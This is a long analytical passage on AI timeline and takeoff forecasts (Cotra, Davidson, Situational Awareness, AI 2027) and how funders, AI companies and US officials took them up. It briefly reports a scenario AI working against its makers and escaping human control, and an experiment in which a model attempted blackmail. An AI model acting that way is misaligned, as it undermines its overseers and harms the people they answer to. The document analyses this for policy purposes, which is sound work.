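That change brings the date forward by nearly nine years, and it concerns the input Cotra had examined least. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", she wrote. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, who found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She was unusually open about this, and anyone could change the number in her spreadsheet. At least one reader replaced all her values with his own and got a median of around 2030. A critic answered that if a method can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, the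 forecaster's intuition determines the result. That goes a little too far, because the spreadsheet at least shows which inputs two forecasters disagree on.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had improved faster than she expected, and she now thought training with short horizons was more likely to be enough. She had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative AI, so part of the ten-year change came from the changed definition rather than from new evidence about AI.

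### Davidson's model of AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, hardware and algorithms improve at rates that do not depend on what AI can already do. Her colleague Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which models a takeoff in which AI gradually takes over the research that improves it. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that using the AI would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them.

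The model treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a changing speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. His evidence was thin, as he admitted, and included the difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the correlation between brain size and IQ in people. The speed depends on three things that multiply together:

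effective compute of the largest training run = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If human investment alone raised effective compute about threefold a year (half an order of magnitude), an increase of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. Modeling investment more carefully lengthened the estimate to about 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution to research shortened it to about five.

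That contribution works as a feedback loop. Suppose AI automates half of the tasks in a field of research. The human researchers can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. AI can also do far more of its half than people used to, though the tasks that people still do limit how much this helps. In a simplified version of the model, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3, so automating half multiplies it by between two and eight. Faster research produces better chips and algorithms, which make the next training run more powerful, and the resulting AI can automate a larger share of the tasks.

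As in the AI Futures Model, the loop speeds up only if each doubling comes sooner than the last. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings in software quality. If AI did all of this research, and the amount it could do grew in step with software quality, each doubling would take about 0.87 times as long as the one before, at least until something else ran short, such as computing power for experiments. Davidson called his estimate of spending growth shaky, and if the figure were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last.

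He then ran the model 10,000 times with different parameter values. The median takeoff lasted about three years, and the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 using Cotra's approach. Takeoff speed was most sensitive to how much computation full automation requires, and he also showed the results for a requirement about 100,000 times smaller.

| | Median requirement about 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement about 10^31 FLOP |
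|---|---|---|
| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |
| Median takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10th to 90th percentile of takeoff | 0.8–12.5 years | 0.5–6.1 years |

Another parameter in this model is the gap between partial and full automation. If the requirement for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI has more time to help with the research.

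The model also leaves out delays in adoption. Its three years describe what AI could do if organisations adopted it, and are easy to misread as a forecast of how fast people would lose their work. In a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that going from actually using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95% would take about ten years, provided the AI stayed under human control. That figure is more relevant to a labour ministry, while a government worried about losing control of AI would care more about the three years and about his guess that superintelligence would follow full automation in less than a year.

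### Reviewers without an editor

Cotra's report went online as a draft, and she asked readers not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting only its graphs on Twitter. It grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic), but she wrote that the conclusions were her own. Holden Karnofsky, who was one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, wrote in *AI Timelines* that machine learning researchers then reviewed the report. He conceded that no robust expert consensus supported such forecasts because no field of experts worked on the question.

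Twenty-seven people gave feedback on Davidson's model, including academic economists, several of his colleagues, and Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later produced *AI 2027*. Open Philanthropy also sought written reviews. An unnamed reviewer filled in one of its questionnaires, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, after reading the summaries and a few key parts in depth and skimming the rest. The comments, each marked by severity, are as detailed as a good referee's report. The reviewer found the report "very thought-provoking" but warned that forecasts of this kind are prone to dramatic misses, and suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years.

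One criticism that the reviewer rated as severe concerned algorithmic progress. The advantage of newer designs over older ones seemed to grow with the size of the training run, so measurements on small image classifiers would understate progress at the scale of advanced AI, perhaps by a factor of several million over the whole route to full automation. Davidson kept a doubling time of two and a half years in the published model. He called it conservative and said that a more aggressive assumption could bring the date forward by two to five years. Both forecasts turned out to be most wrong about algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the date moved to 2030 when John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with newer data on computation and algorithms.

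The reviewer had therefore seen the problem in time, but nobody was responsible for making sure that Davidson dealt with it. In the IPCC, a review editor does this. A journal editor could have held the paper back until Davidson answered the point, though journals also let plenty of weak assumptions through. Open Philanthropy employed Davidson, organised the review and published the paper.

Other criticism came after the drafts were public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that biology was no guide to AI and that Cotra's dates were too late. Kannegieter gave five arguments for later dates in a review that he presented to Davidson and posted online with his encouragement. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, another forum post, compared Cotra's inputs with the predictions of people in a forecasting tournament.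 Spending growth caused more of the difference in results than any other shared input, and the post set aside the tournament's spending figures because its forecasts for 2024 and 2030 already looked badly wrong.

Open Philanthropy also paid for opposing arguments. In 2023 it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on AI risk and on the chance of AGI by 2043. It gave one of the two top prizes to Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who argued that interest rates were too low for financial markets to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years. An essay like this tests the conclusions of Cotra's and Davidson's models against a different kind of evidence, but it can do so without examining the models' inputs.

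Bommasani defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound, and scientific consensus as general agreement among experts as such evidence accumulates. Cotra's spreadsheets and Davidson's interactive model, which Epoch AI coded, do well on transparency and replicability. An assessment panel would also have had to weigh the rival values for algorithmic progress and publish a range that reflected the disagreement. It might still have set its estimate too low, since most of the data came later. But a wider range for that input would have raised the probability of dates around 2030, which Cotra's model put below 10%.

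### What the funder did with the forecasts

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers on Cold Takes, Karnofsky drew on Cotra's report and called it the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats. Cotra went on to run grants for technical AI safety research at the foundation. The foundation is neither a government nor an AI company, so its grants are not policy uptake in themselves, but some of them paid for people who advise governments.

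The forecasts are unlikely to explain Open Philanthropy's interest in AI, which began earlier. The foundation made AI a priority in 2016, when Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University that briefs American officials. Cotra finished her draft report in 2020, so it cannot have prompted these grants, though it may have strengthened a view that the foundation already held.

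The foundation's later grants could have drawn on the forecast. In 2021 it started a fellowship that placed technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and a new organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the programme. In 2023 the foundation gave more than $15 million for work on emerging technology to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American government. The foundation's short public descriptions of these grants cite neither Cotra's nor Davidson's model. The grants are consistent with a belief that AI will become dangerous within decades, but Karnofsky's 2016 estimate would have given the same reason to make them. The documents therefore show that the foundation's leaders adopted a forecast, but not that a date in it determined any grant.

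### Company plans and safety frameworks

In April 2025, Rohin Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company document most closely linked to the compute-based reports and takeoff models. They base their safety plan on the assumptions that today's methods will keep producing better AI, that AI can exceed human ability, and that ability will grow without large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computation grow gradually. They also find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and that automated research could set off a loop of accelerating progress. Because the dates are uncertain, they conclude that DeepMind needs safety measures it could put in place at short notice.

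The last two assumptions about progress, gradual growth and a research loop, are close to Davidson's, and the DeepMind paper draws on his work to discuss them. Shah also knew Cotra's report well, having written one of the first widely read summaries of it in his newsletter. This is uptake of the first degree. But Shah and his colleagues called the year 2030 plausible without deriving it from a model, and someone who accepted Cotra's 2022 distribution, which gave a 15% chance by 2030, could have done the same.

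AI companies also have safety frameworks, documents in which they commit to extra precautions once their models reach stated levels of ability. In 2025, the three best-known frameworks all had thresholds for automated AI research.

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a lower threshold at AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The higher threshold was a year in which effective compute grew as much as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024.
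- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put its "High" level at AI that helped each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. One test for "Critical" was progress from one generation of models to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI that substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could replace any team of its AI researchers at similar cost.

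Like Davidson's model, these thresholds rest on the idea that AI doing AI research could speed up progress so much that people can't respond in time. None of the frameworks cites his model or Cotra's as the source of a threshold. The general idea dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described machines designing better machines.

Anthropic's thresholds resemble a takeoff model, but the evidence suggests they were not based on one. The higher threshold looks most likely to have been borrowed, because it uses effective compute, the central variable in Davidson's model. But Hernandez and Brown had used the term in the 2020 paper on which Cotra relied, and both later joined Anthropic, Brown as a co-founder, so the company and the forecasters could easily have taken the concept from the same place. Their growth estimates also differed. Anthropic estimated that effective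 compute had grown about 35-fold a year, which put its threshold at roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth a year, which would have put the threshold at about 13-fold.

Like the compute thresholds in law, these thresholds contain no dates. A company needs a forecast to decide how soon the precautions must be ready, and the frameworks leave most of that decision to internal planning.

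In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might fail completely at these goals. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described the progress of the company's models by the length of the tasks they could do, which is also METR's measure. But OpenAI didn't publish a timeline model that supported the March 2028 date, or cite anyone else's.

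Unlike a forecast, a target can be reasonable even if it will probably be missed. A company might aim for a date it has only a 20% chance of meeting, because the goal concentrates effort or attracts staff and investors. OpenAI's executives presumably had some forecast in mind, and they had read much of the same research as everyone else in the field. But the target they announced is evidence of the company's intentions and does not independently support anyone's model.

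### One funder for the forecasts and the advisers

The foundation that paid for Cotra's and Davidson's work also paid for many of the people who discussed it. It supported Epoch AI, which built the software for Davidson's model; the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament produced the inputs that rival Cotra's; and GovAI, a research centre that hosted Davidson in March 2023 (*Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). Some of the people involved later entered government, including Christiano, who had advised Cotra and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

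Politico raised a political version of this objection in October 2023, when it reported that Horizon fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics quoted in the article said the network drew attention to speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing, and that it favoured licensing rules that would suit the leading AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI in the same year that it received money from Open Philanthropy.

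The organisations rejected the implication. Open Philanthropy defended its grants as support for independent experts and said Horizon, a separate organisation, ran the fellowship. Horizon said it took no positions on policy and did not direct its fellows' work. RAND said it had responded to government requests and that donors did not determine its findings.

These replies address the charge of taking orders, for which Politico offered little evidence, but they do less to address the concern that a single funder can narrow a debate by choosing whom to support. People who think AI forecasting is a waste of time will rarely apply to a foundation that prioritizes it. The prize for Halperin and his co-authors shows that the foundation was willing to pay for dissent, but it also chose the questions and appointed the judges.

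The objection is much weaker as an account of how particular forecasts got into policy. Politico documented money and access, but it did not produce a briefing, draft or interview showing that a fellow or a RAND researcher had used Cotra's or Davidson's dates. Those dates would also have been an odd choice for anyone trying to frighten officials, because the medians of 2050 and 2043 were later than many AI executives were suggesting by 2023, and the largest known error in both models pushed the dates later.

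## How scenario essays reached the White House and legislators

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read a paper. It was almost certainly *AI 2027*, a scenario essay that the AI Futures Project had published the month before. There is weak evidence that an earlier essay, *Situational Awareness*, led a congressional commission to call for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI, though some people in AI safety credit or blame the essay for it.

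### *Situational Awareness*: two trends and a political forecast

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 from its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI smarter than themselves. That June, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade and some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

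The 2027 date comes from combining two trends. Computation for the largest training runs was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about as much again, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow 10,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4's release in 2023. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra had expected, it would grow about 170-fold.

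GPT-2 to GPT-4 had also taken four years, and Aschenbrenner compared that improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job. The growth rates rest on data, but the school ages are an analogy, and the arithmetic doesn't show that 10,000 times more effective compute will produce a second jump of that size, or that such a jump would be enough for AI to do a researcher's whole job. He also counted on gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent, but those gains are much harder to measure.

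His takeoff forecast is also in orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of algorithmic progress adds up to five. He expected hundreds of millions of automated researchers to make that much progress in a year or less, which assumes at least a tenfold speedup. Davidson had built a model to estimate how far such a speedup would go before something else ran short.

The political chapters of Aschenbrenner's essay are not based on a model. He predicted that Washington would come to take AGI seriously, secure the leading laboratories against Chinese spies and bring AGI research under government direction. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later compared the dated forecasts with events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls had run counter to the security crackdown he had predicted.

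Before publishing "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner discussed his ideas with Karnofsky, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and at least seven others he thanked by name, and unnamed friends commented on drafts. He described his material as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Announcing the series, he wrote that virtually nobody was "pricing in" what was coming. He had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) mentioned, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his view.

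Within two months, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) criticized the essay in detail, arguing that the 2027 date depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. It appeared on Lawfare, a site that many national security officials read, more than three months before the commission issued its recommendation, but nobody was required to respond to it before the essay circulated further.

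### *AI 2027*: trend lines, then a story

*AI 2027* (2025) has five authors. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and in 2021 wrote a shorter scenario that anticipated several later developments, including American controls on chip exports. Lifland had a strong forecasting record, Thomas Larsen had founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialised in AI hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander had volunteered part-time since October 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He rewrote the others' material in a livelier style.

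The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithmic research 50% faster. By January 2027 a new model can triple the pace, and by the end of that year AI surpasses people at every task. In October 2027 a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down, with DeepCent close behind and evidence that the latest model is working against its makers. In one ending they keep racing, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other they slow down and keep control of AI, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

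Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computation, algorithms and benchmark scores. It warns that everything later is less well grounded, because AI starts to speed up its own development and small errors compound. Separate papers on timelines and takeoff supply the dates and speeds for that later part. Specific events could not be derived from trends, such as China nationalising its AI research in mid-2026 and building a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in the scenario. The story was written one period at a time, by asking what would plausibly come next, until it reached an ending. That draft was then discarded and the process was repeated.

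AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 invited people, nearly four times as many as had commented on Davidson's model. The economist Tyler Cowen thought its authors should have submitted it to a journal, while Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the public argument about it was the peer review. In that argument, critics did find real problems in the timeline model, but only after publication, when officials could already have read the essay.

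### What Vance said about a pause

Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Vance for his podcast at the American embassy in Rome. Near the end of the episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance listed several worries about AI and then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he had not listened to that guest's episode. The guest was Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed the week before about a forecast for 2027 in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vance never gave the paper's title, but no other paper fits nearly as well.

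Vance had evidently not adopted the timetable of *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked how likely an AI-driven economic revolution was while the administration was in office, Vance gave no date or probability. He said that new technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them, and that the number of bank tellers had grown since cash machines arrived. He agreed with Douthat that this implied slower change than other people predicted. *AI 2027*, by contrast, describes AI that by late 2026 can do everything a computer science degree teaches. Vance was more worried about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots and about AI destroying cybersecurity.

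Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control. He also said that the government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped Pope Leo would.

People who wanted a pause disagreed about this answer. Some considered it a remarkable success for a piece of writing. Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade, yet the vice president did not dismiss a pause out of hand and raised a sensible question about whether China would join one. Others thought the answer showed complete failure, since a politician who has to choose between a pause and Chinese domination will always reject the pause.

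The hopeful reading gives Vance too much credit, because Douthat supplied both the idea of a pause and the condition that AI was escaping control. Vance only declined to rule a pause out. But the essay is unlikely to have taught him to see AI as a race with China, since the administration already held that view. It is more telling that he left out the strongest argument against racing in *AI 2027*, which is that the winner may not control what it builds. In the race ending, neither government does. Vance feared an AI that obeyed Beijing, so the Chinese half of the plot seems to have made more of an impression on him, or at least came to mind more readily, than the half about AI escaping human control.

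This is first-degree uptake, since Vance read the forecast and talked about it but announced no hearing, bill or plan because of it. The White House had not accepted the forecast's premise either. In August 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, wrote on X that predictions of doom based on a rapid takeoff had turned out to be wrong. Later retellings exaggerated the interview. In one, Vance had invoked the essay's warnings in conversations about international coordination, but in Rome he said of coordination only that he doubted China would go along with it.

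### A Manhattan Project without a citation

In its November 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The proposal is the first recommendation in the report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*. It includes multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others.

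The recommendation does not cite Aschenbrenner or anyone else, and the chapter's endnotes start only in the introduction that follows. The commission listed its sources for the chapter as a hearing in February 2024, consultations with experts, and open-source research. The hearing took place four months before *Situational Awareness* came out. The consultations and research could have included the essay, but the commission's descriptions of them are too broad to show whether they did.

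Commissioner Michael Kuiken described the proposal's origin in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He recalled telling his colleagues, when he proposed it, that they should expect China's progress to surprise them and not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. He spoke of the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project as contracts between government and industry. He did not mention Aschenbrenner, but Axios published an edited excerpt, so the omission doesn't prove much.

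The two texts also differ in places where borrowing would probably have left traces. In Aschenbrenner's project, the core researchers move to a secure site, and he treats the control of superhuman AI as a problem that could end in catastrophe. Neither point appears in the commission's recommendation, which also contains no date, although 2027 was the most quotable number in the essay. The commission's definition of AGI is peculiar because it requires systems to be "as good as or better than" people and also to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is much harder to meet and closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence.

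The remaining similarities are a race with China and a comparison with the atomic bomb, and both ideas were circulating in Washington anyway. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in *Politico* in May 2023. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that allies of Donald Trump were drafting an order for "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. Commissioners may well have read Aschenbrenner's essay, which many people in their field were discussing. But the recommendation would have looked much the same if they had not, so it counts as a resemblance. Even proof of borrowing would not raise it to the third degree, because the commission only advises and took no number from the forecast.

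There was also little evidence for its central premise. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The chapter's key findings on AI do not support his claim. They describe China developing AI for economic growth and military use, and they put the United States ahead in models, advanced chips and total computing power. An assessment panel would have had to ask Helberg for his evidence or state how little confidence it had in the claim.

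In *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, published in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball compared the proposal with Aschenbrenner's argument. He leaned against using the Manhattan Project as a guide to AGI, though he granted that the enormous data centres gave the comparison some force. Ball had also written an article on AI transparency in October 2024 with Kokotajlo, the other essay's lead author. In April 2025 he joined the White House science office, where he helped draft the AI Action Plan that the administration published in July. The plan gives no arrival date for AGI. Ball's career shows that the ideas could reach the White House through personal contacts as well as publications, and that someone who knows a forecast thoroughly can write policy without using it.

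### Titles in official records

Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* on X in September 2024, during her father's election campaign. She held no office, so her post is not policy uptake, though it may have brought the essay to people who would soon hold office. In spring 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, whose footnotes link to the commission's report, her post and the essay one after another. Prince William County in Virginia, which has many data centres, keeps a copy of the Gladstone report on its website. A search of government sites for Aschenbrenner's essay could turn up this copy, but it shows only that somebody filed a report that links to the essay, not that the county read the essay.

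Legislative records also need careful reading. A witness who names an essay at a hearing is usually an advocate who already believed it, and committees in Britain and Canada publish written evidence from many people they never call to speak. Such a mention counts as uptake only when a committee member follows up on it. At the House hearing on AI and China in June 2025, an AI company gave the most specific forecast date.

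Neither the American defence authorisation act for 2026 nor the order for the Genesis Mission is evidence that its drafters used one of the essays. The act required the Pentagon to create an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", whose subjects include AGI. The committee's name can mislead because it resembles that of the AI Futures Project, but "futures" is an old term in military planning, and the US Army set up a Futures Command in 2018. President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, but the program uses AI to speed up scientific research, and its order sets no goal of building AGI.

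### Why stories travel and what they lose

Officials can picture a scenario more easily than a probability distribution. In *AI 2027*, spies steal an AI model, the Pentagon is slow to sign contracts, and the president faces a decision. Officials can recognize their own jobs in the story, and in the slowdown ending the vice president wins the 2028 election. Because a scenario puts events in order, readers can also retell it without understanding the forecasting model behind it.

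Length matters less than it seems to. *Situational Awareness* has about 50,000 words and takes more than three hours to read, but its table of contents gives the whole argument on one page. Axios summarized it in ten points and warned that much of it was speculation. *AI 2027* is shorter and can be read in an evening. Both essays also had advantages unrelated to their form. Their lead authors had worked at OpenAI, and they published after ChatGPT had made politicians curious about AI, whereas Cotra's draft came out two years before ChatGPT. A dry report from the same people in the same month might have spread quite widely too.

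The authors' uncertainty was the first thing lost as AI 2027 reached policymakers. The year 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the essay came out, and he recalled Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15%, 2027 is the most likely year but still has an 80% chance of being wrong. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they kept the story's timeline after his median moved.

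"AI 2027" could easily mislead a hurried reader into taking 2027 as the median date for the arrival of AGI. The year is in the title, and a note describes the AI progress depicted during 2027 as roughly the authors' median guess. That note refers to the speed of progress, which the authors thought could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the same progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In November 2025, seven months after publication and six after Vance's interview, they added a notice near the top saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been only the most likely year.

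Adding detail also makes a forecast less likely to come true. Lifland described this as a tradeoff between being right and being specific. If a plot has six turns, each with a 70% chance given those before it, the whole plot has about a 12% chance. Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because each added detail makes it easier to imagine. The authors acknowledged that their scenario was one of many possible futures, but a politician who remembers it will probably not remember the others.

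Allies also simplified the message. On the day of publication, Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) urged everyone from policymakers to the general public to absorb a forecast with the potential for catastrophe "in just two years". It mentioned the authors' uncertainty and argued that the government should act whether superintelligence was one year away or ten. It also promoted the group's own proposal for national security audits of advanced AI, but did not mention that the group's founder, Larsen, was one of the forecast's authors.

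### What the authors were trying to do

*AI 2027* states in its introduction that its goal is accuracy and that it is not a recommendation. When a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog asked whom the group was trying to reach, Kokotajlo answered that its top priority was to be correct and its second was to explain its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience. Reaching particular powerful groups was "maybe third priority". The project did talk to people in government and to partisans on both sides, but he thought others were better suited to advocacy.

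Another reader told him that this made no sense if he had told everyone that only a year or two remained. Kokotajlo called that uncharitable, because the group had always given probabilities spread over several years. The reader replied that the group had become known for 2027 anyway, and suggested putting its current forecast on the front page. This was a fair point, because if even people who argue with the author on his own blog misjudge how confident the group is, a busy official will probably do so too.

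The ranking plausibly describes how the group divided its time, but an essay for a wide audience with a president and a vice president in its plot was always likely to interest politicians. Aschenbrenner didn't claim to be similarly neutral. He wrote that the free world "must prevail" and wanted Washington to act. The AI Futures Project later moved closer to advocacy too, publishing *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The scenario is built around the group's own recommendations, which include slowing AI research and making the companies more transparent.

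## Arrival dates that officials took from AI companies

Critics can test a timeline model once it is published. METR could count the parameters in the AI Futures Model and show how much one of them changed the result, and John Crox could rerun Davidson's takeoff model with newer data. When a company leader states a date without a model, a reviewer can only ask for the reasons behind it or wait to see whether it is right. The date may still be a good estimate, since AI companies see their own systems before anyone else does, and many of the numbers in published timeline models are guesses. But an official who repeats a company's date can't tell how much evidence supports it.

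### How Anthropic's date lost its caveats

The arrival date that Anthropic gave the American government goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, Amodei wrote that extremely capable AI could emerge as early as 2026 but might take "much longer". When the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It based this on "current research trajectories", which it did not describe, and referred readers to Amodei's essay.

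Anthropic defined powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could use every digital interface available to a person at a computer. It would also work through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or weeks, and could control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The company's wording varied a good deal from one document to the next.

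| Date | Document | Arrival of powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
| March 2025 | Submission to the White House | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's announcement of the submission | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
| June 2025 | Written testimony to Congress | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" |
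| January 2026 | A later essay by Amodei | Perhaps one to two years away, possibly much later |

"As soon as" gives the early end of a range, so a company that saw a one-in-ten chance of powerful AI by 2027 could honestly have written the same words. Anthropic left the phrase out of its announcement and attributed the firmer version to Amodei's essay, which had been the most cautious of the three texts. Semafor then reported that Amodei expected such systems to reach consumers as early as the following year, although the submission had not mentioned a public release.

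The submission also contained an unhedged prediction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, repeated that sentence in Senate testimony in December.

Anthropic later said that many of the Action Plan's recommendations reflected its submission. The plan gives no arrival date for AGI, so the White House could evidently agree with the company about data centres and federal use of AI without adopting its forecast.

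### The hearing of 25 June 2025

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, presented the date to the House committee that deals with competition from China. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Zvi quotes in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had held. According to the transcript, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Clark gave several timelines over 100 minutes. He said that powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027, that his company expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026, that very powerful systems would come in "single-digit years", and that Congress should be ready to discuss the effects on society in three or four years. These statements can be reconciled, because social effects would follow the technology, but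 members who heard only part of the hearing could have come away with very different impressions.

No member asked Clark how he had arrived at the date. Representative Ro Khanna came closest to testing what it implied. He asked how soon the government and industry should agree on tests for dangerous capabilities, and Clark said ideally within a year, so that the tests would exist before powerful AI did. When Khanna asked whether outside verification should be mandatory for some high-risk uses, Clark said it was too early to decide because the tests had to come first. Those answers are hard to reconcile, because Clark's own timetable gave Congress about 18 months to see the tests designed, debate a law and pass it.

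The other two witnesses were less specific. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but that people now spoke of a "San Francisco consensus" that it could come before anyone was prepared. He was describing a belief common in one city rather than a scientific consensus, and a large share of the people there who hold it work for AI companies or invest in them. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, said the technology's development was difficult, if not impossible, to predict.

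Representative Nathaniel Moran said he understood that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, and asked how the United States could benefit while keeping China from doing the same. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. He was referring to an experiment on one of Anthropic's models. Beall said that AI able to build its successors was the red line, and Moran agreed. AI that builds its successors is the central idea of the takeoff models and of *AI 2027*, but neither that essay nor any published timeline model is mentioned in the transcript. Moran could have got the idea from many places, including Clark's widely read newsletter.

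The hearing provides a clear case of first-degree uptake. Representative Seth Moulton worried that Congress might stop states from regulating AI. After Clark told him how little time there was to act, Moulton said he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes that week. The forecast did not prompt the hearing, which was about China, or the AGI safety bill, which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced before Clark spoke.

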